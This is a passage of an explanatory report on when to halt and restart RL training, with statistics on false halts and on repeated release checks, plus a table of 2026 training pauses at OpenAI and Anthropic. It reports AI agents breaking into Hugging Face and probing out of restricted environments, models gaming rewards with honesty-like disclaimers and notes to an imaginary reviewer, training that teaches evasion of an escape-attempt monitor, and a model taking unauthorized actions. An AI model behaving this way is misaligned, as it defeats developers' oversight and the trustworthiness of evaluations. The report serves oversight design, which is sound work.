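After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In research systems, it reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. These precautions were reasonable, but the September incident happened about a month after OpenAI announced them. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the earlier improvements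 had been insufficient.

The second time, OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more attack tests. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. Developers who repair a reward should search for new failures in the same way. For example, a penalty on long answers may stop rambling but teach the model to leave out warnings.

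An outside check is also worth having. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The committee should also record each halt, because without these records a company can't learn how often its alarms are real. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers explain why a trial stopped early and who made the decision.

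### How errors add up over several restarts

Each restart adds looks and so raises the probability of a false halt, but the confirmation rule keeps it low. Adding five restarts with three looks each to the original five looks would raise the probability of a false halt in a flat series from 1.3% to about 5% (own calculation). The plan can limit this probability to 5% for the whole series and state how many restarts it allows.

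Letting a bad model through is the more serious danger. Suppose a fix does nothing, so the new checkpoint is as bad as the one at step 8,000. A single look with a boundary of 1.96 will miss the problem about 10% of the time. If the team tries four such fixes, at least one checkpoint will pass about a third of the time. If the four checkpoints are instead exactly at the 45% margin, at least one will pass 93% of the time (own calculation).

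The final check before release should therefore require evidence that the loss is within the margin, and its error allowance should cover all attempts combined. If a 5% error rate is divided among four attempts, an equally good checkpoint needs about 1,240 verdicts per attempt for a 90% chance of passing, up from about 860 (own calculation). The number of attempts must include abandoned ones, since leaving them out understates the chance that a checkpoint passed by luck. Every attempt should also use the same comparison checkpoint, or small losses could accumulate across restarts.

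### When the human check becomes a target

The training team learns whether each restarted model passed, even if it never sees the win rates. If it keeps changing the training until a model passes, it is still optimising against the human evaluation. Fresh labels remove the part of the apparent improvement that is due to luck, as they do for the choice of the best checkpoint.

Over many attempts, though, the team may also find changes that make answers more appealing to these evaluators without improving the answers. The apparent improvement will then show up on new prompts too, because the evaluators still have the same weaknesses. Anthropic's honesty reward went wrong in a similar way, since the model learned to produce disclaimers, which resemble honesty.

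Training can also teach a model to evade its monitor. If every detected escape attempt lowers the reward, the model can earn more either by behaving well or by avoiding detection. When Anthropic adapted its classifier for escape attempts to higher-risk RL environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

A reserve evaluation set offers some protection. Before the run, the developers set aside prompts that nobody will use at ordinary looks, and recruit evaluators who will not otherwise work on the run. They use this set only to decide whether a restarted model is fit for release, and tell the training team only whether it passed. Once the team changes the training in response to a result, the set is no longer independent, so a plan that allows four attempts needs four sets. Writing the prompts in advance is fairly cheap,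 and the developers pay for labels only on the sets they use.

At least part of the reserve should measure quality differently, for example through an expert audit of factual claims. New evaluators with the same three minutes and instructions as the old ones will probably also accept persuasive wrong answers.

### Which stops in 2026 responded to falling quality

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed five interventions of this kind in 2026.

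| When | Company | What it stopped or discarded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of Mythos Preview's RL training | Signs of reward hacking |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to production RL environments, for about a month | Faulty environments and accidental training on reasoning |
| Summer | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Security |
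| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Security |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | Security |

Only the February rollback responded directly to a model getting worse in the sense that matters for a harm boundary. The April freeze dealt with conditions that can cause such a decline, and it stopped changes to the environments, not training. The summer and September pauses followed security incidents. Fortune described OpenAI's summer pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that its summer pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

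Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how large a drop in quality, measured on how many human verdicts, would make it stop a run, though OpenAI did set a 30-minute limit for clearing serious security alerts. The February rollback seems to have depended on staff recognising strange behaviour. They caught the notes to an imaginary reviewer this way, but a gradual fall from 50% to 42% in a blind comparison would be much harder to notice by reading answers.
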